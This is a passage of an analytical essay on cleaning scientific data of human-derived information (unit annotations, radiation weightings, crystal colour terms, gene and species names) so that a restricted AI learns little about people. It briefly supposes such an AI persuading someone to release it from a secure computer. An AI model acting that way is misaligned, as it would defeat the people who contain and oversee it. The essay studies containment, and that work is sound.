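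Schadow and McDonald clearly would have preferred to leave out annotations, which they describe as "meaningless by definition". They included them because people "deeply believe that they need annotations", and because they expected users to ignore or only partly adopt any code that banned them. Annotations go in braces so that a program can find and discard them.

A program can easily remove annotations because braces can't contain other braces. It deletes everything from each opening brace to the next closing one. If an annotation stands alone, the program replaces it with 1, so {RBC}/uL becomes 1/uL rather than /uL.

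| As written | After stripping | What the record loses |
|---|---|---|
| {RBC}/uL | 1/uL | The things counted were red blood cells |
| kg{wet'tis} | kg | Somebody weighed the tissue wet |
| mg{creat} | mg | The substance was creatinine |
| g.m/{H.B.} | g.m | The figure is for one heartbeat |

Every entry in the last column is scientifically useful. Human blood has several million red cells per microlitre and several thousand white cells, and without annotations both counts have the unit 1/uL. If nothing else in the record identifies the cells, a model's input would appear to contain a single quantity that varies a thousandfold for no reason.

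The obvious remedy is to move this information into its own field, with a controlled vocabulary for the thing counted. Someone would first have to reconcile the spellings. Health Intersections' *Extending UCUM?* (2023), by a developer of health-data software, notes that one system may write {tabs} where another writes {tablets}. A request accepted by HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, recommends keeping the content of braces to a minimum and sending the readable text in a neighbouring field. That is sensible for hospitals, but it doesn't help a restricted AI unless the engineer also checks that field.

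### Who decides what is metric

Only the atoms that UCUM marks as *metric* can take a prefix, so kPa is valid and a kilofoot is not. A metric unit usually comes from a reproducible natural phenomenon and scales by powers of ten, whereas older units tend to come in series related by halves, twelfths or sixteenths. But these distinctions don't settle every case. Geologists write Ma for a million years, which is invalid in UCUM because its table marks the year as non-metric.

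Schadow and McDonald concede that the distinction is "a cultural phenomenon, subject to change, just like language". They compare it to judging whether someone has used a word correctly, where an answer that is clear at one time may need revising later. They also admit that they put customary units such as the foot in square brackets partly to stigmatise them.

This is good evidence that even a formal code for machines depends on human usage, but weaker evidence that a model can learn much about people from the code. The metric column is a few hundred yes-or-no answers, which hold at most a few hundred bits, and the model learns them only once. The published commentary reveals more about people because it contains opinions on medieval measures, American surveyors and food labels. An engineer should give the model the tables and leave out the commentary.

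### Units that describe people

Many old units were based on the body or on farming, such as the foot, the fathom, the grain (a grain of barley) and the acre (the land somebody could work in a morning). The smoot, which UCUM sets at 67 inches, was the height of Oliver Smoot, a student whose friends used him to measure a bridge near Boston in 1958.

These origins matter less than they seem to. A modern foot is exactly 0.3048 metres, and a model that sees that number in a million records learns no more about feet than it did from the first. The choice of unit, however, can reveal something new in each record. If half the weights in a database come from American clinics, and only those clinics use pounds, the unit provides up to one bit of information per record about where the patient was. Some units are even more specific. When the United States adopted the modern foot in 1959, surveyors complained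 that their old records used a slightly different one, so Congress let them keep it. The two differ by about two parts in a million, so the symbol [ft_us] adds almost nothing to a measurement of length, but it strongly suggests that an American surveyor recorded it.

Other units have people built into the numbers. BIPM lists four SI units that include physiological weighting: the candela, the lumen, the lux and the sievert. The first three measure light, and the aim, according to BIPM's guidance on the candela, is a result that matches how bright the light looks to a human observer. Luminous flux, in lumens, is

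Φ = 683 × Σ V(λ) P(λ)

where P(λ) is the power of the light in watts at each wavelength λ, and V(λ) is the sensitivity of an average human eye to that wavelength, on a scale from 0 to 1. One watt of green light at the eye's peak gives 683 lumens. One watt of deep red light at 650 nanometres gives about 73, because V is only 0.107 there, and one watt of infrared gives essentially none. A model that saw both the spectrum and the lumens for enough lamps could work out the whole curve.

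The sievert measures radiation dose weighted by the harm it does to people. The physical starting point is the *absorbed dose*, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram, in grays. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) turns this into an *effective dose*:

E = Σ w_T Σ w_R D

D is the absorbed dose in one tissue from one type of radiation, w_R is larger for more damaging types, and w_T reflects how much that tissue contributes to the overall harm. Alpha particles have a w_R of 20 and the lungs have a w_T of 0.12, so one milligray of alpha radiation to the lungs adds 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 millisieverts.

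The weights are judgements, and they change. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) revised them to reflect newer biology. Radiopaedia, a medical reference site, gives the weight for the gonads as 0.20 before the revision and 0.08 after it. The same ten milligrays of gamma rays to the gonads therefore counted as 2 millisieverts under the old weights and 0.8 under the new ones. ICRP also defines its dose quantities for an average person, leaving out sex, age and individual sensitivity.

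This reveals little about what people want. The eye's response to red light is a physiological fact that would hardly help an AI predict what its operators want. The sievert is more relevant, because the ICRP's measure of harm accounts for how often a cancer kills and how many years of life are lost to it. Those choices reflect something of what people consider bad, but only in a couple of dozen numbers.

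One UCUM unit for allergens is defined by patients' skin reactions. An extract has 100 of these units per millilitre if a prick test raises a weal averaging 7 millimetres across in 30 people with the allergy. UCUM also has units for homeopathic remedies, which practitioners make by repeatedly diluting a substance. A "30C" remedy has been diluted a hundredfold thirty times, a factor of 10⁶⁰, so it almost certainly contains none of the original substance. Schadow and McDonald used to convert these units into dilutions, but stopped in 2010 because homeopaths hold that the shaking between steps matters as well. If a vial contains only solvent, nearly all the information the unit adds is about what somebody believed.

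BIPM defines the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, and the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Caesium and light behave the same way whoever measures them, but BIPM's member states chose the two large integers so that the new units would match the old ones. The old second goes back to a Babylonian way of dividing the day. The integers have only 19 digits between them, so a model could learn little from them except that somebody once divided the day into 86,400 parts.

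### Converting to SI and dropping the symbols

A defender of restricted AI could reply that most of this is avoidable, because an engineer can convert every measurement to base SI units, delete the symbols and keep the numbers. The conversion factors are easy to find. BIPM's *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026) announces a longer list of them and an explicit statement that non-SI units have no special status in the SI.

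The reply is right about feet, pounds and spelling. Once every length is in metres, no explicit label distinguishes the American surveyor from anyone else. But the original units still leave traces in the numbers, because people round their measurements before they are converted. *Changing U.S. Extreme Temperature Statistics* (2017) uses daily records from 1,218 American weather stations, all in whole degrees Fahrenheit. In kelvins, readings of 70, 71 and 72 °F become 294.26, 294.82 and 295.37, and the steps of 5/9 of a kelvin show that the original scale was Fahrenheit.

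This works in practice. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) tested which scale each thermostat user used. It converted all the temperature changes to Celsius and checked whether they were multiples of half a degree Celsius or of one degree Fahrenheit. Only about 2.5% of users fitted neither pattern.

The engineer could blur the steps by adding a random amount, up to half a Fahrenheit degree either way, to every temperature. For the Fahrenheit readings, this raises the typical error from about 0.16 kelvin with rounding alone to about 0.23 kelvin. That is probably acceptable for weather but not for a precise chemistry experiment, and it seems like a lot of accuracy to lose to hide which country a thermometer was in.

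Conversion doesn't help with the weighted units. The candela is already a base unit, so it can't be converted to anything simpler. Lumens alone don't determine the physical power, since 100 lumens could be 0.15 watts of green light or 1.4 watts of deep red. UCUM's *arbitrary units*, which include the allergen and homeopathic units, have no conversions either. Their meaning depends entirely on a particular laboratory procedure.

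Conversion makes things worse for radiation units. The gray and the sievert both reduce to joules per kilogram, and UCUM gives them the same definition. An engineer who converts one milligray of alpha radiation and the corresponding 20 millisieverts gets 0.001 and 0.020 joules per kilogram. The second number still includes the human weighting, but its unit no longer shows that. BIPM says the gray and the sievert got separate names because confusing them could endanger people's health.

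Dropping unit symbols also removes physical information that has nothing to do with people. Torque and energy have the same base units, as do heat capacity and entropy, so BIPM advises against using a unit alone to identify a quantity. Without units, even a length and a mass look alike. A better rule would be to convert each measurement to SI base units and replace the symbol with the exponents of those seven units. A pressure would then carry (−1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which contains no English but still shows the model what kind of quantity it is. A second field, filled from a short approved list, could distinguish quantities that have the same exponents, such as torque and energy.

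For the weighted units, the engineer should keep the physical measurement where one exists, such as a lamp's power at each wavelength instead of its lumens, or the absorbed dose in each organ instead of the sieverts. Dropping sieverts loses little scientific information, because specialists already prefer organ doses when they estimate the risk to a particular person.

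## Crystal colours: twelve permitted words for human colour categories

Chemists usually publish the structure of a crystal as a Crystallographic Information File (CIF), a text file of named fields that programs can read. Most fields hold numbers, such as the distances between atoms, but for the colour field a chemist looks at the crystal and picks a word. Like a reading in lumens, the word depends on human eyes as well as on the sample, and it also depends on where people divide one colour from the next.

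### Counting the permitted colours

The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) maintains the dictionary that defines these fields. Its *Core dictionary (coreCIF) version 2.3.1* permits twelve primary colours: colourless, white, black, gray, brown, red, pink, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet. The chemist can add a modifier from a second list. In *Core dictionary (coreCIF) version 2.4.5*, these modifiers are light, dark and ten words ending in -ish, such as "reddish" and "bluish". A third list covers lustre. The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), which archives protein structures, uses the same scheme, and its *Data Item _exptl_crystal.colour_lustre* lists only clear, dull and metallic. The chemist can therefore write "bluish-violet" or "metallic-green".

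The modifier and the lustre are both optional, which gives 13 choices for the first and 4 for the second:

12 × 13 × 4 = 624 combinations

Forty of the 624 combinations name the same colour twice, since there are ten pairs like "greenish-green" and each can take four lustre options. Others, such as "dark-colourless", make little sense. Even if chemists used all 624 equally often, an entry would carry only about 9.3 bits (log₂ 624), and the primary word alone carries at most 3.6 bits.

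The first three tests have clear but conflicting results here. The vocabulary is closed, which makes the field look like data. It is also compositional, because anyone who knows the words can interpret "bluish-violet" without having met it before. But the combinations can only describe a colour, so the field is still data under the expressiveness version of the compositionality test. Under the English-token test, the field is language because every value consists of English words.

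Chemists don't have to use the closed lists. The IUCr also provides a free-text colour field, with "dark green" as its example. wwPDB's *Data Item _exptl_crystal.colour_primary* marks the closed field as optional and unused in current entries. Jablonka, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *A data-driven perspective on the colours of metal–organic frameworks*, found 162 colour names in the Cambridge Structural Database for a single family of crystals, in which organic molecules link metal atoms. An engineer could easily convert "straw yellow" to one of the twelve words, but would have to guess at "jonquil", "buff" and "claybank".

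### Eleven basic colours and the World Color Survey

The wavelengths in a rainbow change continuously, with no physical break between green and blue. *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) cites estimates that the eye can distinguish nearly two million colours, while an average person can recall about thirty categories. Some categories don't correspond to any wavelength. Brown, for example, is an orange that looks dark next to its surroundings.

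In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same eleven categories. The English terms are white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. The standard list for describing crystals is almost the same. It contains ten of these words, replaces "purple" with "violet", and adds "colourless" for transparent crystals.

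Berlin and Kay had data from only 20 languages, mostly from one speaker each, and all the speakers lived around San Francisco and also spoke English. The World Color Survey addressed these weaknesses by asking speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, to name 330 standard colour chips. These speakers lived in small, non-industrial societies.

Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used the survey to test whether colour terms agree across languages more than chance would predict. They located the centre of each term in a colour space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look, then summed the distances from each term to its nearest counterpart in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial datasets by rotating each language's terms around the colour circle by a random amount. This kept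 the spacing within each language but removed any agreement between languages. The real terms clustered more tightly than in any artificial dataset. The centres of individual speakers' categories also gathered at the positions of the eleven English terms, averaging 153 per colour chip there and 61 elsewhere.

The boundaries of colour categories vary between languages much more than the centres do. In Kay and Maffi's *Green and Blue*, a chapter of an atlas of the world's languages, only 30 of 120 languages have separate basic terms for green and blue. Another 68 use a single term for both, which linguists call "grue", and 15 have a term that covers black as well as green and blue. But 98 of the 120 separate red from yellow. A language can also gain a boundary over time. According to *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, the Himba language once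 had a single term for blue and green but now has two.

The colour field therefore contains information about people. The centre of "green" probably depends largely on eyes and surroundings that most people share, but its boundaries depend partly on language, so a model that finds separate greens and blues in crystal records has learned a little about the language the chemists were writing in.

### Locating the green–blue boundary

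A simplified example shows how quickly a model could find such a boundary. Suppose each crystal reflects light of one wavelength, and the database records both the wavelength and the colour word. Every chemist switches from "blue" to "green" at the same wavelength, b, which lies between 470 and 520 nanometres (nm), a range R of 50 nm. The database has N crystals with wavelengths scattered at random across this range.

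1. The model sorts the crystals by wavelength. All the blue ones come first, then all the green ones, so b must lie in the gap between the last blue crystal and the first green one.
2. On average, neighbouring crystals are R/(N + 1) apart.
3. The average distance from b up to the first green crystal is also about R/(N + 1). It isn't half that, because b is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one.
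4. The same is true going down to the last blue crystal, so the expected width of the gap is about 2R/(N + 1).

With 99 crystals this comes to 2 × 50/100, or 1 nm. If the model guesses the middle of the gap, its average error will be about 0.25 nm.

The number b is a fact about people, since no property of the crystals changes abruptly at that wavelength. It could not be found from the wavelengths alone, so it counts as excess human information, I(H; L | X). Narrowing the range for b from 50 nm to 1 nm provides log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits, and each doubling of the number of crystals adds roughly one more. A system that could choose which crystals to show a chemist would need only six labels to narrow the range to 1 nm, because each label would halve the remaining range.

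Real chemists disagree about borderline colours. A simple way to model this is to let the chance of the label "green" rise gradually with the wavelength x:

P(green) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − b)/s))

The number s sets how gradual the change is. If s is 5 nm, chemists call a crystal 5 nm to the green side of b "green" about 73% of the time. There is no longer a clean gap, so the model has to fit the curve, and its typical error is about √(Rs/N). With 99 crystals that is 1.6 nm. The model can still reach 0.1 nm, but it needs 25,000 crystals, whereas without noise the gap shrinks to that width with 999. The fitted curve also gives s, which measures how much people disagree. If the records identify the laboratory, the model can estimate a separate boundary for each one.

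In practice, people disagree widely about which colour a name describes. Jablonka's team asked people to pick the colour that each of the 162 names suggested, and collected 4,184 choices. The median difference between responses for the same name was about 10 units on a standard scale of colour difference, twice what printers tolerate. Only black, white, red, yellow and "whitish colourless" were within that tolerance.

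Most crystals also reflect a mixture of wavelengths, which the eye reduces to three signals, one for each type of cone cell:

c_k = Σ S_k(λ) P(λ), for k = 1, 2, 3

P(λ) is the light's power at each wavelength, as in the formula for lumens, and S_k(λ) is the sensitivity of the k-th type of cone. Two different spectra can produce the same three signals and look identical. With three signals, the boundary is a surface in three-dimensional space instead of a point on a line, and the model has to infer the cones' sensitivities as well as the surface's shape. That takes many more labelled crystals, but the result would contain more information about human vision than a single wavelength does. Lighting adds further noise, because the light a crystal reflects depends on the lamp and the brain only partly corrects for this.

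### Whether labels make networks see colours as people do

A network can also acquire human colour categories without seeing any colour words. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) started with a network that had learned to name objects in photographs. They froze it and trained a new final layer to sort images by hue, using examples from a few narrow bands of the colour circle. They then checked how it classified the hues in between. When they moved the bands, the borders between classes mostly stayed in about seven places, which suggests that the network had colour categories of its own. These borders largely agreed with those of ten human observers. The border between green and turquoise was the least sharp, and people also vary most there.

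The researchers then trained a network of the same design on the same photographs, but only to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. Its colour borders did not resemble human ones, so object names seem to have helped. A list of a thousand objects can lead a model to human colour categories without containing any colour words, and a reviewer who approves a field by reading its list of values could miss this.

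However, object names are not necessary. Akbarinia compared 24 networks trained on the same images for different tasks. The best reproduced 82% of people's categories for a set of standard colour chips, and the worst only 16%. Networks that classified objects or scenes did well, and those that judged depth or found edges in three dimensions did moderately well. Networks that removed noise from images, or compressed and rebuilt them, failed.

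The images themselves may also have supplied human information. Akbarinia compared the networks with a much simpler method, which assigned each chip to the nearest typical colour by its red, green and blue (RGB) values and matched people 68% of the time. Networks trained on object names reached at most 76%, so the names may have added rather little. Digital images use three colour values per pixel because human eyes have three types of cone. Every network in these experiments therefore started with data already fitted to human vision, unlike a restricted AI trained on full spectra.

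Captions made a bigger difference than object names. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, reached 95%. In *Alignment and Refinement*, a conference poster covering 21 networks, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) conclude that language strengthens existing colour distinctions rather than creating new ones. But models that use text also learn naming habits. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that these models name the same colour differently depending on the object.

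Recent comparisons with *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels, also suggest that labels aren't essential for learning human colour categories. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven networks with a model of 86 overlapping colour categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. The networks' colour groupings matched the human categories about equally well whether they had learned from labels, captions or images alone. The networks differed when Igali and Shamoi measured degrees of membership, such as a colour being mostly green but slightly blue, and removed the part explained by ordinary colour distance. On this measure, networks trained to fill in hidden patches of an image scored up to 0.47, while the best of the others scored 0.28.

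This seems to conflict with Akbarinia's finding that networks trained to rebuild images fail. The results probably differ partly because Akbarinia counted only the winning category for each chip. Filling in a missing patch may also require a network to learn more about a scene than copying it does.

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, likewise rank self-supervised networks above label-trained ones, this time for sensitivity to small colour differences. But their scores are hard to interpret. For each reference colour, they sampled 500 others, half of them inside the region that people can't distinguish from it, and took the 250 that the network placed closest to it. The best network's overlap score was only about 0.22, lower than the 0.33 or so expected from choosing 250 at random.

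Labels seem to matter more for objects than for colours. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), some label-trained networks placed over 40% of objects in the same categories as people did. In the main comparison, networks trained without labels or language stayed at chance, about 15%.

A very short list of labels may be enough to teach a network to judge similarity much as people do. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, used an existing network to divide photographs into a few broad groups, then trained new networks to predict only the group. With eight groups, a label carries at most three bits, slightly less than one of the twelve colour words can carry. The new networks still matched people's judgements of which objects are alike better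 than CLIP or networks trained on 1,000 categories did.

This weakens the case for closure as a safeguard, because limiting the bits in each label doesn't ensure that a model will organise the world differently from people. Mehta and Bonner's labels did not have to supply all of the human-like structure, since the photographs already contain much of it. The choice of groups still mattered, as groups based on raw pixel values produced only a weak match with brain activity. The experiments don't cover similar labels attached to spectra or crystal structures, which would be more relevant to a restricted AI.

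### Replacing the word with a measurement

Colour boundaries look fairly harmless. Knowing where people divide green from blue would hardly help an AI please an auditor or persuade someone to let it out of a secure computer. A few dozen numbers would describe the boundaries between all twelve words reasonably well.

A chemist's choice of word can carry more information than where the boundary lies. Chemists use colour to judge whether a synthesis has worked, so one who expected a green product may be more inclined to call a borderline crystal green. Only about a third of the colour names that Jablonka and colleagues collected describe intensity, so adding "light" or "dark" may partly reflect the chemist's habits. Like the technicians' quality flags, these choices can add new information in every record. The boundary calculation also works for any cutoff people apply to a measured quantity,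 including cutoffs behind labels that encode social judgements.

An engineer could avoid all this by replacing the word with a measurement, but some measurements of colour are themselves based on human vision.

| Record of colour | Example | What it takes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | straw yellow | Category boundaries and the writer's choice of comparison |
| Permitted word | yellow | Category boundaries |
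| Munsell code | 2.5YR 3/3 | Steps of hue, lightness and saturation spaced to look even |
| RGB values | 214, 196, 110 | The three-signal design of the eye |
| Spectrum | Reflected power at each wavelength | At most, the choice of which wavelengths to measure |

The Munsell code comes from IGSN's *Colour*, part of a standard for describing physical samples, where the words "Dark Reddish Brown" follow it. Jablonka's team recommend photographing each sample beside a colour card and recording calibrated RGB values. That would help chemists compare results, but the spectrum, which a spectrophotometer can measure, would be better for a restricted AI.

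Nobody can do this for old records without going back to the crystals. Jablonka and colleagues knew of no large set of reliable optical measurements for their family of crystals, and calculating spectra from the larger structures would take too much computing. Of more than 100,000 structures, about 9,000 had a colour word. The team used the survey to turn these words into colours and trained a model on 6,423 structures to predict colour from chemistry. Its median error was 17 units, while people typically disagreed with each other by 10. The words are therefore noisy but scientifically useful, and deleting them would remove most of what the database records about how these materials interact with light.

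A model needs both the colour word and some measure of the light to locate a boundary between colour categories. When a record contains a spectrum, the engineer can delete the word and lose almost no scientific information. When a record has only the word, a model can't locate the boundary from it, so the engineer can keep the word, preferably after converting any free text to one of the twelve permitted words.

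This doesn't hide the boundary completely. A model could learn from the first group of records to predict a crystal's spectrum from its structure, then compare its predictions with the words in the second group. Prediction errors would blur the boundary much as disagreement between chemists does. In the single-wavelength example, even if they raised s to 10 nm, 5,000 suitable crystals would locate the boundary to about a third of a nanometre, provided the errors weren't systematically biased. An engineer who keeps the colour words should assume the model will learn where people draw the lines between colours, which seems a small drawback given the chemistry it would also learn.

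## Gene symbols and species names: looking for English words

A filter that removes English words would catch all twelve permitted colours. It does much worse on gene and species names, which people have made from English phrases, Latin, surnames and jokes, and often shortened.

### How genes get their names

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves the names of human genes. It had named 44,476 of them by September 2025, according to *Genenames.org* (Seal, Braschi and colleagues, 2025). Each gene gets a short symbol (such as BRAF), a longer descriptive name, and a number (HGNC:1097 for BRAF).

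Researchers who find a gene usually propose a symbol, and the committee checks it against its rules, consults specialists and negotiates. *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2020) requires a symbol to be unique and inoffensive, and to contain only capital letters and digits. It should not spell a common word or a proper name. The longer name must be in American English and is usually the symbol written out. One team published a gene as MP31, for "micropeptide of 31 amino acids". The committee doesn't allow names that count amino acids, so it approved MLDHR, for "mitochondrial lactate dehydrogenase regulator".

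Nearly every human gene symbol is therefore abbreviated English. Taken literally, the rule "remove tokens that come from English" would delete almost the whole column. A word-list filter can enforce only a weaker rule, which removes just the tokens that still spell English words.

Fruit-fly geneticists have had more freedom in naming genes. In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan found a fly with white eyes and named the mutation *white* (Moorhouse, 2005, *The Evolution of Gene Nomenclature*). Later researchers kept naming genes after what goes wrong when the gene is broken. Larvae without a working *hedgehog* gene are covered in spikes, and embryos without *tinman* develop no heart, like the character in *The Wizard of Oz*. Seringhaus, Cayting and Gerstein (2008, *Uncovering trends in gene naming*) collected over a hundred unusual names from several species. Flies with a faulty *drop dead* gene die quickly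 as their brains deteriorate, and 32 genes that affect long-term memory are named after Pavlov's dogs.

EMBL's *Bagpipe and Pokemon, or how not to name a human gene* (2020) explains that some of these names reached human genetics because the committee tries to give a human gene the same name as its counterpart in another species. One human counterpart of *hedgehog* is SHH, short for "sonic hedgehog", after the video-game character. Mutations in SHH can cause severe brain malformations, and the name is awkward for doctors to explain to parents. The committee no longer accepts names of fictional characters. The symbol for the human counterpart of *tinman*, NKX2-5, doesn't reflect that name. The human counterpart of the worm gene *unc-45* kept the letters but not their meaning. In worms they stand for "uncoordinated", while the human gene is named "unc-45 myosin chaperone".

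### How species get their names

A species name has two words, a genus and an epithet, as in *Homo sapiens*. Biologists treat both as Latin, whatever language they came from. The epithet may describe the organism, indicate where it lives or honour a person. To honour a person, the biologist naming the species adds a Latin ending to the surname, usually -i or -ii for a man and -ae for a woman. A frog and a barberry that Darwin collected in Chile are named *Rhinoderma darwinii* and *Berberis darwinii*. A surname can also become a genus name. *Begonia* is named after Michel Bégon, who owned slaves, as ZME Science's *Leading botanists vote to rename hundreds of plant species with racist names* points out.

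Botanists voted in July 2024 to change a group of epithets that includes *caffra* because of what the word had come to mean. It goes back to an Arabic word for "infidel", and in scientific names it indicated that a plant came from south-eastern Africa. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Botanists say no to racism* reports that people have widely used the word as a racist insult since apartheid. A Brazilian botanist told the magazine that people were embarrassed to say the names aloud.

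The motion passed by 351 votes to 205 in a secret ballot. Smithsonian magazine's *Botanists Vote to Remove Racial Slur From Hundreds of Plant Species Names* puts the number of affected names at more than 200, while the Linnean Society's *International Botanists Vote to Change Offensive Plant Name* (2024) puts it at over 300, including fungi and algae. The new spelling also varies between reports. The coral tree *Erythrina caffra* becomes *Erythrina affra* in Botany One's *Changing times in botanical communication at Madrid Congress* (2024) and *Erythrina afra* in Pesquisa FAPESP.

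Nobody had discovered anything new about the coral tree, so this is good evidence that a species name can carry social history unrelated to the species.

### Running the filter on ten names

The table shows what the word-list filter finds in ten names when its list contains ordinary English words but no proper names. A false alarm is a match with a word that the name didn't come from. A miss is an English phrase or a trace of people that the filter lets through.

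| Name | Pieces | Share found | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *drop dead* | drop, dead | 100% | English description of the mutant fly | Correct |
| CAT | cat | 100% | Catalase, an enzyme | False alarm |
| WARS1 | wars | 100% | An enzyme that handles tryptophan, abbreviated W | False alarm |
| *Boa constrictor* | boa, constrictor | 100% | Latin, which English borrowed | False alarm |
| *Begonia grandis* | begonia, grandis | 50% | Michel Bégon, and Latin for "large" | False alarm and miss |
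| LFNG | lfng | 0% | "Lunatic fringe" | Miss |
| MARCHF1 | marchf | 0% | "Membrane associated ring-CH-type finger 1" | Miss |
| *Rhinoderma darwinii* | rhinoderma, darwinii | 0% | Charles Darwin | Miss |
| *Erythrina caffra* | erythrina, caffra | 0% | A term that became an insult | Miss |
| *Quercus robur* | quercus, robur | 0% | Latin for "oak" and "hard timber" | Correct |

These ten cases were chosen to be difficult, so the filter's two correct results don't show how accurate it would be on a whole registry. Its errors are more useful, because they show that it finds words in symbols that spell them by coincidence and misses English that has been abbreviated. MARCHF1 contains an abbreviation inside an abbreviation, because the "ring" in its full name originally stood for "really interesting new gene".

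A larger dictionary would catch more of the real English but also raise more false alarms. For example, a dictionary that included "airn", a Scots word for iron, would flag the gene symbol AIRN. That symbol replaced AIR, which was too hard to search for. *A short guide to long non-coding RNA gene nomenclature* reports over 220,000 unrelated results for AIR in a database of medical papers, against ten relevant ones for AIRN.

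### How often gene names spell English words

Computer scientists have measured the overlap between gene symbols and English words because it causes trouble for programs that look for genes in research papers. In *Biological Nomenclatures*, Tuason, Chen and colleagues (2004) compared the official gene symbols of four organisms with 74,550 English words that each appear in at least two dictionaries.

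| Organism | Official symbols | Symbols that are English words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19,175 | 307 | 1.60% |
| Fruit fly | 43,394 | 731 | 1.68% |
| Yeast | 5,117 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Roundworm | 3,221 | 0 | 0% |

Three of the same researchers, Chen, Liu and Friedman, extended the count to 21 organisms in *Gene name ambiguity of eukaryotic nomenclatures* (2005). They found that 0.57% of official symbols matched English words when capitalization also had to match. In *Gene and protein nomenclature in public databases* (2006), Fundel and Zimmer included synonyms and longer names and used a different word list. They got 0.01–0.3% for yeast and 0.55–2.4% for flies, depending on how they compiled and matched the names. The 2.4% for flies represents 2,208 names, including *We*, *gel*, *fold* and *inactive*.

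The rates are low, and they differ between organisms mostly because the naming rules differ. A standard yeast symbol is three letters and a number, which leaves little room for words, while fly geneticists can use whole phrases.

The overlaps also depend heavily on the method. The worm's overlap is zero because only whole symbols were matched, and worm symbols normally end in a number. A filter that splits at digits and hyphens would find "him" in *him-8* (high incidence of males) and "pie" in *pie-1* (pharynx and intestine in excess). Fundel and Zimmer's lexicon contained neither *legless* nor *Washed eye* as an entry, although it had the separate words. The choice of list matters even more. Fundel and Zimmer cite overlaps of 7–28% from Chen, Liu and Friedman for flies, humans, mice and rats, using a list of medical terms, and suggest that added abbreviations may explain the high figures.

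Even at a rate of 1.6%, deleting the matches could remove important data. A record of how active a gene is in some tissue is useless without the gene, so the model would lose 307 mouse genes because of how their symbols are spelled. Replacing each symbol with an arbitrary code avoids that loss.

### Symbols that software read as dates

The gene committee has been removing English words from gene symbols because Microsoft Excel was converting symbols such as MARCH1 and SEPT1 into dates, often in lists so long that nobody noticed. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, one study found such errors in roughly a fifth of published datasets. The committee first tried telling people how to change their settings, according to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), but could not reach everyone who keeps genes in a spreadsheet. In 2019 it changed 27 symbols instead, including MARCH1 to MARCHF1,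 SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and DEC1 to DELEC1.

The 2020 guidelines list these changes among the acceptable reasons for renaming a gene. They also allow renaming symbols that are common words, such as WARS and CARS (now WARS1 and CARS1), and pejorative ones, such as DOPEY1 (now DOP1A). The added digit lets someone searching the literature separate the gene from the word, but a filter that discards digits still matches WARS1 to "wars".

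Renaming also doesn't repair old files. A gene column from 2015 may still contain dates such as "1-Mar" and "1-Sep". The filter would catch "1-Mar", because "mar" is an English verb, but not "1-Sep".

### What a tokeniser does to names

Language models don't usually read whole words. A program called a *tokeniser* first cuts the text into pieces, and a common way to build one is *byte-pair encoding*, which repeatedly joins whichever two neighbouring pieces occur together most often. Suppose the training data contains only four enzyme names, lipase, ligase, kinase and lactase:

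1. The tokeniser starts with single letters. The pairs a–s and s–e each occur four times, and no other pair occurs more than twice.
2. It breaks the tie by joining a and s into "as".
3. The pair as–e now occurs four times, so it joins them into "ase".

After two joins, the tokeniser has isolated "ase", the ending biochemists use for enzymes, without any information about enzymes. A model trained on the tokenised records could then learn that things whose names end in "ase" tend to speed up reactions. From veterinary records, it could similarly learn that "itis" goes with swelling and raised white-cell counts, which is most of what the ending means. Both inferences require only names alongside measurements, with no English prose.

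These traces mainly reflect biology. The gene committee deliberately gives related genes a common root, as in KLF1, KLF2 and KLF3, so the shared letters give a model a useful hint about which genes belong together. Endings on species names reflect biology less consistently, since -ii and -ae often show whether the species was named after a man or a woman.

Reusing a tokeniser built from ordinary English text adds a little more information from English. It might split *legless* into "leg" and "less", which links that gene to every other name containing "leg". Building the tokeniser from the filtered records reduces this problem, but a model can still learn endings that are common in those records.

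### Whether a word is language without a reader

A sceptic might say that English words in gene symbols and species names don't matter, because a word is language only to a reader who knows the language. To a model that has never seen English, *white* is a five-character string that appears in data about certain flies, and *qzvxk* would do equally well. If the sceptic is right, an engineer can leave English-derived tokens in the data and concentrate on keeping out prose.

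For single names, this argument is largely right. A model couldn't learn from a table of plants and locations that *caffra* is an insult. It would learn that the word goes with plants from south-eastern Africa, which is what the botanists who coined the names meant by it. Human readers who lack the background also miss what lies behind a name. Seringhaus and colleagues call names from popular culture opaque to anyone who doesn't know the reference, such as the fly gene *tribbles*, named after the *Star Trek* creatures that reproduce uncontrollably. Likewise, readers can't learn anything about Pavlov from the spelling of his dogs' names.

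The argument is weaker for the longer names, because a registry of them may be enough to teach a model some English. If human gene names average five words, the committee's list contains about 220,000 words, slightly more than the sample of IBM manuals that McEnery and Wilson used. Each name is also attached to a gene whose sequence and behaviour are available to the model. The model could plausibly learn what distinguishes a "receptor" from a "regulator", and that English puts describing words before nouns. This vocabulary describes molecules and not motives, so it isn't dangerous in itself, but it would help the model understand any stray English that gets past the filter.

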